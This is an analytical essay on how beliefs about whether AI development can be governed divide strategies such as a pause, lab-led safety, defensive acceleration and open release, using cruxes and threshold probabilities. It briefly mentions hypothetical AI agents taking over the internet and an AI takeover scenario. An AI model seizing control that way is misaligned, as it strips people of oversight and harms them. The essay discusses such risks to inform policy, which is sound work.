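# Beliefs about whether AI development can be governed, and how they divide AI strategies

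## Four AI strategies and the belief they leave unstated

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that people use to try to influence how artificial intelligence develops and what becomes of it. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about what to do. Some want governments to halt it, some build it themselves in the hope of building it well, some want to speed up the technologies that protect against it, and some want to publish it for anyone to use. Their recommendations depend partly on how large they think the risk is, and partly on a belief they seldom state in full about whether anyone can steer technology and, if so, who can and for how long.

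Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland illustrate how the belief can divide people who both take the danger of AI seriously. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei feared that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Lifland's stated goal is to prevent "existentially dangerous" AI until people know how to build it safely. Yet in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then to try very hard to negotiate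 an international slowdown.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI development is infeasible. If one company abstains, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies abstained, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. Lifland does not assume that China would agree to a deal, but he thinks the chance is good enough to try for one first. He would resume development only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Much of their disagreement over whether to stop or build carefully comes from different guesses about what companies and states can be persuaded or forced to do. But Amodei also points to the benefits of AI and believes that developers can make it safe, while Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American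 lead over China allows.

### The strategies and their advocates

A pause is a halt to the training of more capable frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), by one country or by agreement among several. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, takes the strictest position. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they call for an international ban with real monitoring and enforcement, citing the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as partial precedent. Pause advocates disagree about how to achieve a pause. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi (2026) discussed a dispute between supporters of a coordinated global pause and campaigners who put "stop unilaterally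 and raise awareness" first, though Zvi thought the practical difference was smaller than it looked.

Lab-led safety is the strategy of building frontier AI inside companies that prioritize safety, to influence how everyone else builds it. Anthropic is the clearest example. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and attracts staff who care about safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that rivals then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. Since September 2026 he has also argued for "pacing", meaning slower development without a halt.

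Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, relies less on restraint. Its advocates want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and air filtration against engineered pathogens or software that resists intrusion, and they prefer decentralised ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named the idea in 2023. It closely resembles differential technology development, an older proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to advance safer or protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Advocates of d/acc don't need a treaty, but they must believe that money and effort can change the order in which inventions arrive.

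Open release means publishing a model's trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back afterward. Meta did this with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with its own, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has long defended the practice. Many of its supporters fear a few companies or governments controlling AI more than they fear wide access to it. In response to Amodei's September essay, for example, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

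Accelerationists reject most of this. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) mainly that restraint does harm, because markets discover what people need and regulators get in the way. Others go further and hold that steering is futile. The online movement that calls itself effective accelerationism has told its followers that nobody can stop the acceleration and that they may as well embrace it. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because anyone who warns that regulators will wreck AI progress concedes that regulators can affect it. If steering is futile, the pause cannot work, and neither can much of d/acc.

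### Governability

Governability is the degree to which deliberate action can change the pace, direction, access or use of a technology. Pace is how fast the technology advances, which a pause aims to change. Direction is which inventions come first, which d/acc aims to influence. Access is who has the technology. Export controls on chips restrict access, and open release widens it. Use is what people do with the technology, and most ordinary regulation applies here.

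A person may think one of these can be steered and another can't. In January Amodei called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable" and, in the next paragraph, proposed to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment. This would hold them back for a few years, and democracies could use the time to build more carefully. On that view, a handful of governments can control access for a limited period, and doing so gives them a little control of pace. The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, relies on regulating use. He expects any emerging technology to develop in whatever direction is profitable, and regulation to change what is profitable by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Somebody who agrees with Karpf about use could still agree with Amodei that no treaty will stop the training of larger models. The claim that "AI cannot be governed" is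 therefore too vague to argue about until the speaker has said which of the four things cannot change, who would be trying to change it, and over what period.

Scholars have long debated a more general version of the belief. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, with little room for social choice, and that society then adapts to it. In the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who remarked that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The opposite view, called the social construction of technology, is that people's interests, institutions and values shape which technologies exist and what they do. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, report that researchers who study science and technology have conclusively rejected determinism.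 According to the introduction to Smith's collection, historians who look closely at where technologies come from mostly regard them as social products open to democratic control.

The scholarly verdict against determinism settles less about AI than it seems to, because a technology can be entirely social and still be very hard for any one person or group to steer. (Determinism also has better arguments than its reputation suggests, which are discussed later.) Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI and rivalry between the United States and China are social facts that don't follow from the mathematics of neural networks, yet a single company may be as powerless against them as against a law of nature. Tudge and Schmitt infer that society can reconstruct what it has constructed. They may be right, but the inference requires some group of people able to act together, and Amodei and Lifland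 disagree about whether such a group exists.

### Cruxes, and why this one stays hidden

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning in workshops, built a method of argument called "double crux" around this idea. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about, and where changing their minds about B would change their minds about A. In CFAR's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms" and B is the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. B is a double crux if the supporter of uniforms would stop supporting them on learning that B is false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that it is true. The pair can then look for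 evidence about B, since they agree that their answer to A depends on it.

The two people define their terms, preferably with numbers or specific cases, and each writes down possible cruxes before they compare lists. For each candidate they find, both imagine it turning out the other way and honestly check whether their conclusion would change. If B is still too vague to investigate, they look for a belief C that B depends on. Real beliefs are often more complicated, and CFAR allows for someone who has eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough. Sabien's handbook version, *Double Crux*, is labeled "preliminary/tentative".

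To apply the method to the opening pair, let A be "the United States should pause and seek a deal" and B be "China would accept and keep an agreement to slow down". B looks like a crux for Lifland, at least on how long the pause should last, since he would resume development if the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. It is less clearly one for Amodei. A reliable agreement would remove his worry that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first, but the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can make it safe would still be reasons against a pause. So the two may disagree about B without sharing a double crux.

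Exercises of this kind are rare in the AI debate, partly because people tend to present the belief about governability as a background fact, as in "It is coming anyway". Amodei begins one argument from "a world with a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and concludes that how they build it matters enormously. The conclusion follows, but Amodei treats the number of actors as given, when governments might change it through control of chips or by law. A passive verb can hide the same assumption. On the first page of the January essay, Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which leaves out who is handing it over. He does argue for the premise in that essay, in a few paragraphs of the conclusion, after five long sections on the risks.

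Pause advocates also make a background assumption about whether AI can be governed. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether world leaders will recognize the danger, but say that if they do, stopping is not unrealistic. This treats persuasion as nearly all of the difficulty, though persuaded leaders might still distrust one another or fail to detect cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares do call for monitoring and enforcement, but their optimism about solving these problems is as much a belief about governability as Amodei's pessimism is.

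People have ordinary reasons to leave such a premise unargued. Those who work together usually share it, so nobody asks for a defence. CFAR observes that people in a hostile argument also have an incentive to obscure what their beliefs rest on, because opponents cannot attack a premise they cannot see. Tudge and Schmitt also suspect self-interest, because determinism suits those who have gained wealth and power through technology by making their choices look inevitable. They may be right about the motive, but a company that benefits from believing AI is unstoppable could still be correct.

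### How earlier work sorted the camps

*The Stories We Govern By*, a paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev from the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), compares what three rival camps believe about AI's future, using one manifesto-like text from each. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents those who fear human extinction, and Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. The third text is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a leading voice among critical scholars, who care most about present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. The paper examines each text's vision of the future, its picture of social order and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and whether it presents AI's course as inevitable or leaves room for human agency.

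Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three accounts of agency. MIRI presents human extinction as virtually certain unless states cooperate on a global "off switch". Andreessen rejects determinism in theory, but they read him as treating free markets as the only way to prosperity and government as an obstacle to a course already set. DAIR insists that people can refuse to build harmful systems, yet it expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities organise against it. Each account treats the future as fixed unless its own remedy is adopted. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments catalogue actual harms, test policies in small pilots and revise them as results come in. They anticipate the objection that nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that allows no second attempt. They reply that one could point to the many AI failures so far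 that have been observable and correctable, but they leave open whether that pattern will hold.

Two earlier studies that they summarise address governability more directly. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found competing views of how far law can or should guide technological advance. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach add that such talk can become hard to reverse, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

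The comparison of manifestos covers only three short texts, so it necessarily leaves a good deal out. It includes no text from lab-led safety, defensive acceleration or open release, the strategies that most divide people who fear AI but still want to build some of it. Two of its three camps would reject those strategies. It does not separate pace from direction, access or use, although MIRI is chiefly concerned with pace and DAIR with the other three. It also leaves open whether any of the claims of inevitability is true. Its category of determinism groups the belief that nothing can stop AI with the opposing belief that only a treaty can. MIRI's off switch presupposes that rival states can together halt a technology worth trillions of dollars and keep it halted, which is about the boldest claim anyone in the debate has made about how far AI can be governed.

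## When a belief about governability decides the strategy

An international pause can work only if four conditions hold. The states that can train frontier models must agree to stop, someone must be able to detect cheating, and someone must enforce the rules against those who cheat. Political support must also last through changes of government, even though a pause might delay medical advances. Pause advocates are betting on all four conditions, while critics who call a pause unrealistic often have only one or two in mind.

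### Four conditions and their product

Modest disagreements about each condition can lead to a large one about the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic thinks states have a 0.6 chance of agreeing. Given an agreement, she puts the chance of detecting cheating at 0.8, of enforcement at 0.7 and of lasting support at 0.7. These multiply to 0.24, so she expects the pause to fail about three times in four. An optimist who gives the same conditions 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85 would get 0.52 and think the pause slightly more likely than not to succeed. The two never differ by more than 0.2 on any one condition, and they might hardly notice their disagreement if they discussed only inspections.

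Splitting the claim up also helps to find out which part of it someone doubts. In *An easy coordination problem* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace turns the conditions into questions for people who blame the AI race on overpowering forces. She observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what the difficulty is for them. If the four decided they wanted a mutual pause, would it not happen? Could they not win over the other people they need, or work out verification and policing? She grants that one of those people is the leader of China, and asks what exactly the problem is there.

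Her questions are partly rhetorical, but people have answered them. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, so their doubt is about detection and enforcement. Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk, sees more of the difficulty in reaching an agreement. He thinks that the American and Chinese governments each have the power to stop their own companies from racing recklessly, but that they would have to be far more convinced of the danger to use it while a rival might race on than if they had no rival.

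Multiplying the probabilities in such a chain is exact only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The figure for enforcement, for example, should be the chance of enforcement in a world where states have signed a deal and can catch cheats, but people easily estimate how likely enforcement looks today instead. This mistake matters because the steps share causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, there is an even chance that some accident badly frightens the leaders of both countries. If it does, each of the four conditions has a 0.9 chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.4 chance. Each condition then has an average chance of 0.65, and multiplying four of those gives 0.18. The correct answer is 0.34, about twice as high, because all four conditions tend to hold together when the leaders are frightened. One condition can also make another less likely. Strict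 inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes states less willing to sign.

The number of conditions can also mislead, since ten conditions at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35, and a determined critic can always think of ten. The chain also describes only one path to a halt. *Against Racing to AGI*, a paper on the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task), proposes cooperation instead of racing but adds "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". That allows for states holding back because they fear the response, with or without a treaty. If such a route had an independent 0.2 chance of working, the sceptic's chance of a halt by either route would rise from 0.24 to 0.39. Her 0.24 is therefore too low as an estimate of whether anyone can halt AI, though it is a fair estimate of whether one treaty would work.

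### The threshold probability

Whether 0.24 is enough depends on the stakes. Let V0 be the value of carrying on without a pause, Vs the value of a pause that succeeds and Vf the value of one that fails, on any scale where higher is better. Someone who attempts a pause with a chance p of success gets Vs with probability p and Vf the rest of the time, so the attempt is worth, on average,

p × Vs + (1 − p) × Vf.

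Attempting the pause is better than carrying on when that sum exceeds V0. If success is better than failure, rearranging gives

p > (V0 − Vf) / (Vs − Vf).

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. Its numerator is the loss from trying and failing, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. The threshold rises as failure gets worse and falls as success gets more valuable.

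Suppose carrying on is worth 50, a successful pause 80 and a failed pause 30, because a failed pause lets less careful developers catch up. Attempting a pause is then the better choice if its chance of success is above 20/50, or 0.4. The sceptic puts that chance at 0.24, which makes the attempt worth about 42, so she carries on. The optimist puts it at 0.52, which makes the attempt worth about 56, so he pauses. They recommend opposite policies even though they share the same values. Governability is a double crux for them because either would switch sides if they accepted the other's estimate.

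With different values, the belief about governability stops being a crux. If carrying on is worth only 25, even a failed pause, worth 30, is better, so both people should attempt a pause however unlikely it is to succeed. If a successful pause is worth only 45, nobody who values carrying on at 50 should attempt one, even if it were certain to succeed. The belief can therefore decide a person's strategy only when carrying on is worth more than a failed pause and less than a successful one. The table adds two cases in which only the value of a failed pause changes.

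| Carrying on (V0) | Successful pause (Vs) | Failed pause (Vf) | Threshold | Sceptic (0.24) | Optimist (0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 30 | 0.40 | carries on | pauses |
| 25 | 80 | 30 | below 0 | pauses | pauses |
| 50 | 45 | 30 | above 1 | carries on | carries on |
| 50 | 80 | 45 | 0.14 | pauses | pauses |
| 50 | 80 | 10 | 0.57 | carries on | carries on |

Real people hold the positions in most of these rows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so they put the value of carrying on near the bottom of the scale. A failed pause could hardly be much worse, so their threshold is close to zero, and they have little reason to stop asking for a treaty even if one is unlikely. Amodei disputes the value they put on carrying on. He argues that careful developers can change the odds of disaster, and he rejects the idea that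 AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, good work inside the companies raises V0, which raises the threshold for a pause.

Other people doubt that a successful pause would be good. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, raises the worry that a pause could hold so well that nobody ever lifts it. Barnett was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief pause. But anyone who fears a permanent pause would have to count more effective enforcement against the plan.

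The value of a failed pause moves the threshold a long way and deserves more attention than it gets. Shulman argues that if the United States halted early and alone, China would close the gap, and both countries would have less slack for safety work when AI became truly dangerous. He compares this to nuclear disarmament, saying he favours international agreements to cut arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons at once and then face extortion from Russia and China. He also warns advocates against intermediate goals that would make a global deal only slightly more likely to succeed but leave things much worse if it failed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly thinks that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because it lets governments adjust the speed in both directions.

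Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, takes the opposite view of a halt by one country. Her organisation wants an international pause, but she thinks even an American one would make the world safer than none, because foreign developers follow American frontier research and would take longer to reach the same insights alone. On that view, a failed attempt at a global pause is still better than carrying on, and the threshold is below zero. In the same discussion, someone suggested asking how good it would be if China credibly paused alone, and then how much of the answer applies to the United States. Shulman accepted that a lone pause might go well, but on balance he expected the gap to close. He and Elmore could settle much of this disagreement by studying how quickly Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, without forecasting anything about treaties.

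An advocate can also try to reduce the harm from failure. Lifland, for example, plans to look for ways to slow China down if the talks fail. If that fallback kept a failed pause at 45 instead of 30, even the sceptic should agree to the attempt. This assumes that the fallback would work, which is another claim about what governments can do.

### How much evidence it takes

If p does decide the matter, one can work out how strong the evidence must be to change a recommendation. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

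The sceptic's probability of 0.24 (0.2352 before rounding) gives odds of about 0.31, and a threshold of 0.4 gives odds of 0.67. To reach the threshold, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, such as an event that has a 66 percent chance of happening if the pause would succeed and a 30 percent chance if it would fail. The optimist starts from odds of 1.08, so evidence about 1.6 times more likely if the pause would fail than if it would succeed would bring him down to the threshold.

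These are small numbers. Two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 1.5 each would be enough to move the sceptic, and neither would seem dramatic at the time. The sceptic and the optimist can also agree about what to do without agreeing about p. Evidence with a ratio of 2.2 raises the sceptic to 0.4 and the optimist to about 0.7. She no longer has a reason to oppose him, even though he is far more confident than she is.

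In practice, people disagree about the ratio. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, Soares and another participant discussed whether the same run of governance news gave them more hope. The other participant found it plausible that the world would now start relating to AGI quite differently, in ways that might help a lot. Soares doubted that a shake-up could fix something so far from working. They agreed on what had happened but differed over how surprising it would have been in a world that was going to fail anyway, which the news could not resolve. Stating ratios in advance would guard against some of this, because it is harder to dismiss an event as meaningless after naming it as the thing to watch for.

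### Barnett's objection

The sceptic and the optimist discussed so far share their values and differ over p. In a 2025 reply to Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Barnett argued that the actual quarrel between accelerationists and pause advocates does not fit this pattern. Sharpe had described AI development as a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think the race was madness but nobody wanted to urge caution while others pushed ahead.

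Barnett answered that the two camps disagree about how dangerous rapid AI progress is and how much its benefits are worth. The people who run AI companies, he argued, would die in a catastrophe with everyone else, and they would share in higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs whichever company finished first. Their private incentives therefore already reflect much of the harm and benefit to society, and if they press on, they do so because they think extinction unlikely or care a great deal about the upside. Barnett called this an ordinary disagreement over facts and values. He also said that restraint can go wrong in the same way as haste, because a politician who slows AI gets the credit at home while the delay harms the whole world. In terms of the threshold, he was claiming that the camps differ over V0 and Vs, and hardly over p.

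Sharpe conceded that the strong incentives might do harm by discouraging people from thinking about the risks. But he described a case that Barnett's account seemed to leave out. Two people can each press a button that pays a million dollars and has a 10 percent chance of killing them both, and every press makes the next one more dangerous. They agree on all the facts, yet each has a reason to press first if he suspects the other will.

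Shulman replied that a company joining a race already under way weighs only the risk it adds to what its rivals are doing, not the whole risk to the world. That added risk is small, and the private gains are very large. A company a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. Some leaders also fear who else might win. Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leadership would do with AGI. Each company can therefore accept a little extra risk, and the next company then measures its own addition from the new, higher level. Honest disagreement about the risk makes the problem worse, because the least worried developer sets that level.

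Barnett agreed that a narrow lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy, and that progress would probably be slower without competition. But he denied that the effect was large enough to show that society would be better off at a meaningfully slower pace.

Shulman in turn conceded something to Barnett. He doesn't think most AI companies or governments would want an indefinite global ban even if they could coordinate perfectly, because they believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Neither would leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, nor Shulman himself. But he thinks many of them would want a year or two for testing and safety engineering just before AI became very powerful, if no rival were close behind. Barnett's account therefore fits these leaders' view of an indefinite ban. They would rather carry on than have even a successful ban,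 so no treaty could be reliable enough to change their minds. They would prefer a successful pause of a year or two to carrying on, however, so p can decide whether they support one. Governability may therefore be a crux for someone considering a short pause, but not for the same person considering a long one.

Some accelerationists don't fit either side's description neatly. Adam Kaufman, commenting on *Winning the power to lose*, pointed out that not all of them think the risk is near zero, and that people can understand the dynamics completely and still act differently. This counts against the view that the camps differ only over danger. It counts less against Barnett's position, which allowed for people who accept the danger for the sake of the benefits.

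Barnett also offered a test of whether AI companies truly preferred collective restraint and felt forced to race. If they did, they would lobby for measures to slow everyone down, while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew in 2025, they were not lobbying for such measures. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Amodei published his essay in the morning, and an hour later Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman and Hassabis followed by the evening. The employees had already asked the American government, in their July statement, to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

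The four public endorsements are roughly what Barnett said he would expect to see if he were wrong, though they fall short of sustained lobbying abroad. Later the same week, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described an industry split over a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was a bid for regulatory capture (bending regulation to their own advantage) or an election-season "psyop". Berkowitz also thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If companies seeking favourable rules would have made the same statements, the statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not change anyone's beliefs.

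Sacks's dare is a poor test, however. A company that wants everyone to slow down, but expects to lose if it slows down alone, would fail it just as a bluffing company would. Barnett had seen this, so his version allowed for companies that race while they lobby. A better sign would be a company's support for binding rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals.

The reasons behind the September statements still partly support Barnett. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months, and his first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He had come to see the current pace as more dangerous and changed his recommendation, as one would expect from Barnett's account. But by November he supported only pacing, and he still called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Barnett's account explains the disagreement between Andreessen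 and Yudkowsky well, but it is less useful for people who already fear AI, because more of their disagreement is about what rivals will do.

### Asking for the crux

The simplest way to learn whether someone's strategy depends on their belief about governability is to ask them, and people have occasionally done so. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to AGI, had argued against an "entente", the strategy in which democracies try to build advanced AI before China does. A reader named Akash asked him whether any circumstances would make him give up on cooperation and support an entente. Akash also asked what anyone should do if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders simply wanted AGI as quickly as possible.

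Tegmark did not name such circumstances. He rejected the assumption that either country would hold back only because of a deal. He argued that uncontrollable AGI would disempower both the American government and the Chinese Communist Party, so each would forbid it at home out of self-interest, and the two would then have a shared reason to stop everyone else. He thought they had not yet done so because a well-funded disinformation campaign had kept their leaders from understanding the payoffs. His strategy therefore depends on persuading the two governments rather than on getting them to sign an agreement. This implies that he would have to reconsider if a government fully understood the danger and raced anyway.

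On the same point, another reader thought the two countries would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other had, and he expected confirming this to be much harder than with nuclear weapons. Someone else replied that leaders who truly believed building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill them would not need to check on anyone. That is correct if the leaders are certain. But a leader who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and a large prize is in the position Shulman described, and the rival's conduct matters a great deal to that leader.

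Akash answered his own question by saying that the United States should first try in good faith for verifiable limits. If strong evidence showed that a major power refused to cooperate, he thought the remaining options were to reach AGI before that power or hope that it changed course. He thought the evidence was still far from good enough, and he warned that many people had an incentive to claim otherwise. Lifland has since made a similar commitment by stating when he would resume development.

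Amodei has also named a crux, and it is technical. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise fits poorly with his January argument that if one company abstains, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If that argument is right, stopping would spare Anthropic blame but do little to lower the risk.

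Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to collect the cruxes in a narrower dispute between people who all want an international agreement. One group favours a global shutdown of the kind MIRI proposes. The other favours "Plan A", in which AI development continues under international control for as long as developers can show that they can keep their models in check. Arnold listed the beliefs that seemed to divide them:

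- how bad it would be if China ran a superintelligence;
- whether an agreement could survive 30 years, during which nations or companies might suddenly pull out;
- whether people could get useful safety research out of AIs well beyond today's but short of superhuman;
- whether an AI takeover might leave humans relatively well off;
- how poor the current plans for making AI safe are.

He later said he knew of nobody whose strategy depended on the fourth. He also named three supposed cruxes he did not accept, including the claim that a shutdown is politically harder than Plan A. He argued that both would begin with whatever cooperation governments would agree to, and that once governments had carried out all of Plan A, a shutdown would be only two or three steps further.

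One supporter of Plan A thought a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than a democratic one, but this wasn't central to his view, and he would make concessions on it to improve the chances of building AI safely. Political difficulty didn't decide the question for him either. He suspected that a shutdown would be slightly harder to achieve than Plan A, but he wasn't sure, because people who dislike technology might prefer it to a plan that automates large parts of the economy. The 30-year duration mattered most to him, because such agreements had often broken down in war games he and his colleagues ran.

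A war game shows what a few players did in an afternoon, which is little evidence of how often real governments would defect. But the concern about duration is sound, because small yearly risks accumulate. An agreement with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has about a 77 percent chance of lasting five years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. At 99 percent a year, it would have a 74 percent chance of lasting thirty. Two people who agree on everything about signing, inspection and enforcement could still support different treaties because their estimates of the yearly chance of survival differ by four percentage points.

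## The argument that technology follows a fixed path

Some people think that no treaty, however long it lasts, can do more than delay a technology as useful as AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the strongest recent statement of this view. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate every job in the economy, and they were explaining why they saw no lasting future in AI that only assists workers. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. If they are right, a permanent ban on advanced AI has almost no chance of success.

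### The Mechanize essay

The argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and his co-authors call this structure of dependencies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

The essay's first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On the same day in February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for an American patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave the patent office notice of a nearly identical device. The essay also cites the more recent case of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained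 in 2022. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like it first existed around 2020.

The second kind of evidence comes from civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet they had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional soldiers, as Spain did. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses and their relatives.

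They then turn to technologies that people have restrained. In their view, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did much the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread to several states. They accept human cloning as a genuine but weak counterexample, since it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

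Barnett and his co-authors argue that AI fits the rule because machines can in principle do any task. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Companies and countries that kept humans in the process would fall behind those that did not. In their view, the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They would hasten it, because they expect medical cures and material abundance to outweigh the harms.

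That last step depends on a value judgement. Someone who accepted the whole prediction but expected full automation to go badly would have a reason to wait or to obstruct it. The essay also concedes that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. It has to, since nobody can hasten an event whose date is fixed. The essay therefore leaves the pace of development partly open, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now.

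### Why inventions might come in sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) made a more cautious case for a fixed sequence. He believed that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill and nuclear power had to follow electricity. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention and the fact that technology rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. He also thought that scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be capable of in twenty-five or even fifty years, which they couldn't do if inventions arrived at random.

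He explained the sequence by two limits on what a society can build, its knowledge and the ability of its workshops. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders made with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts and adapt their own products, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

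Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and claimed only that the idea was plausible enough to investigate. He also thought that rewards and policy influence where technology advances. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not spread in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

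Heilbroner thought technology felt like an outside force because markets had released technical change while the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. He called determinism a problem of a particular period, which would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On his account, much of what looks fixed results from a lack of institutions, which people could build. The Mechanize essay instead attributes the fixed path to physics and unavoidable incentives.

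Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It allows for different routes to that outcome. The reasoning is that neglecting a line of research only postpones the result, because better instruments and general knowledge keep making the research easier, until it takes very little effort. The conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might stay too difficult forever, or people might never develop one particular technology even as they invent all the others. Advocates of a permanent ban on superintelligence hope for the second outcome.

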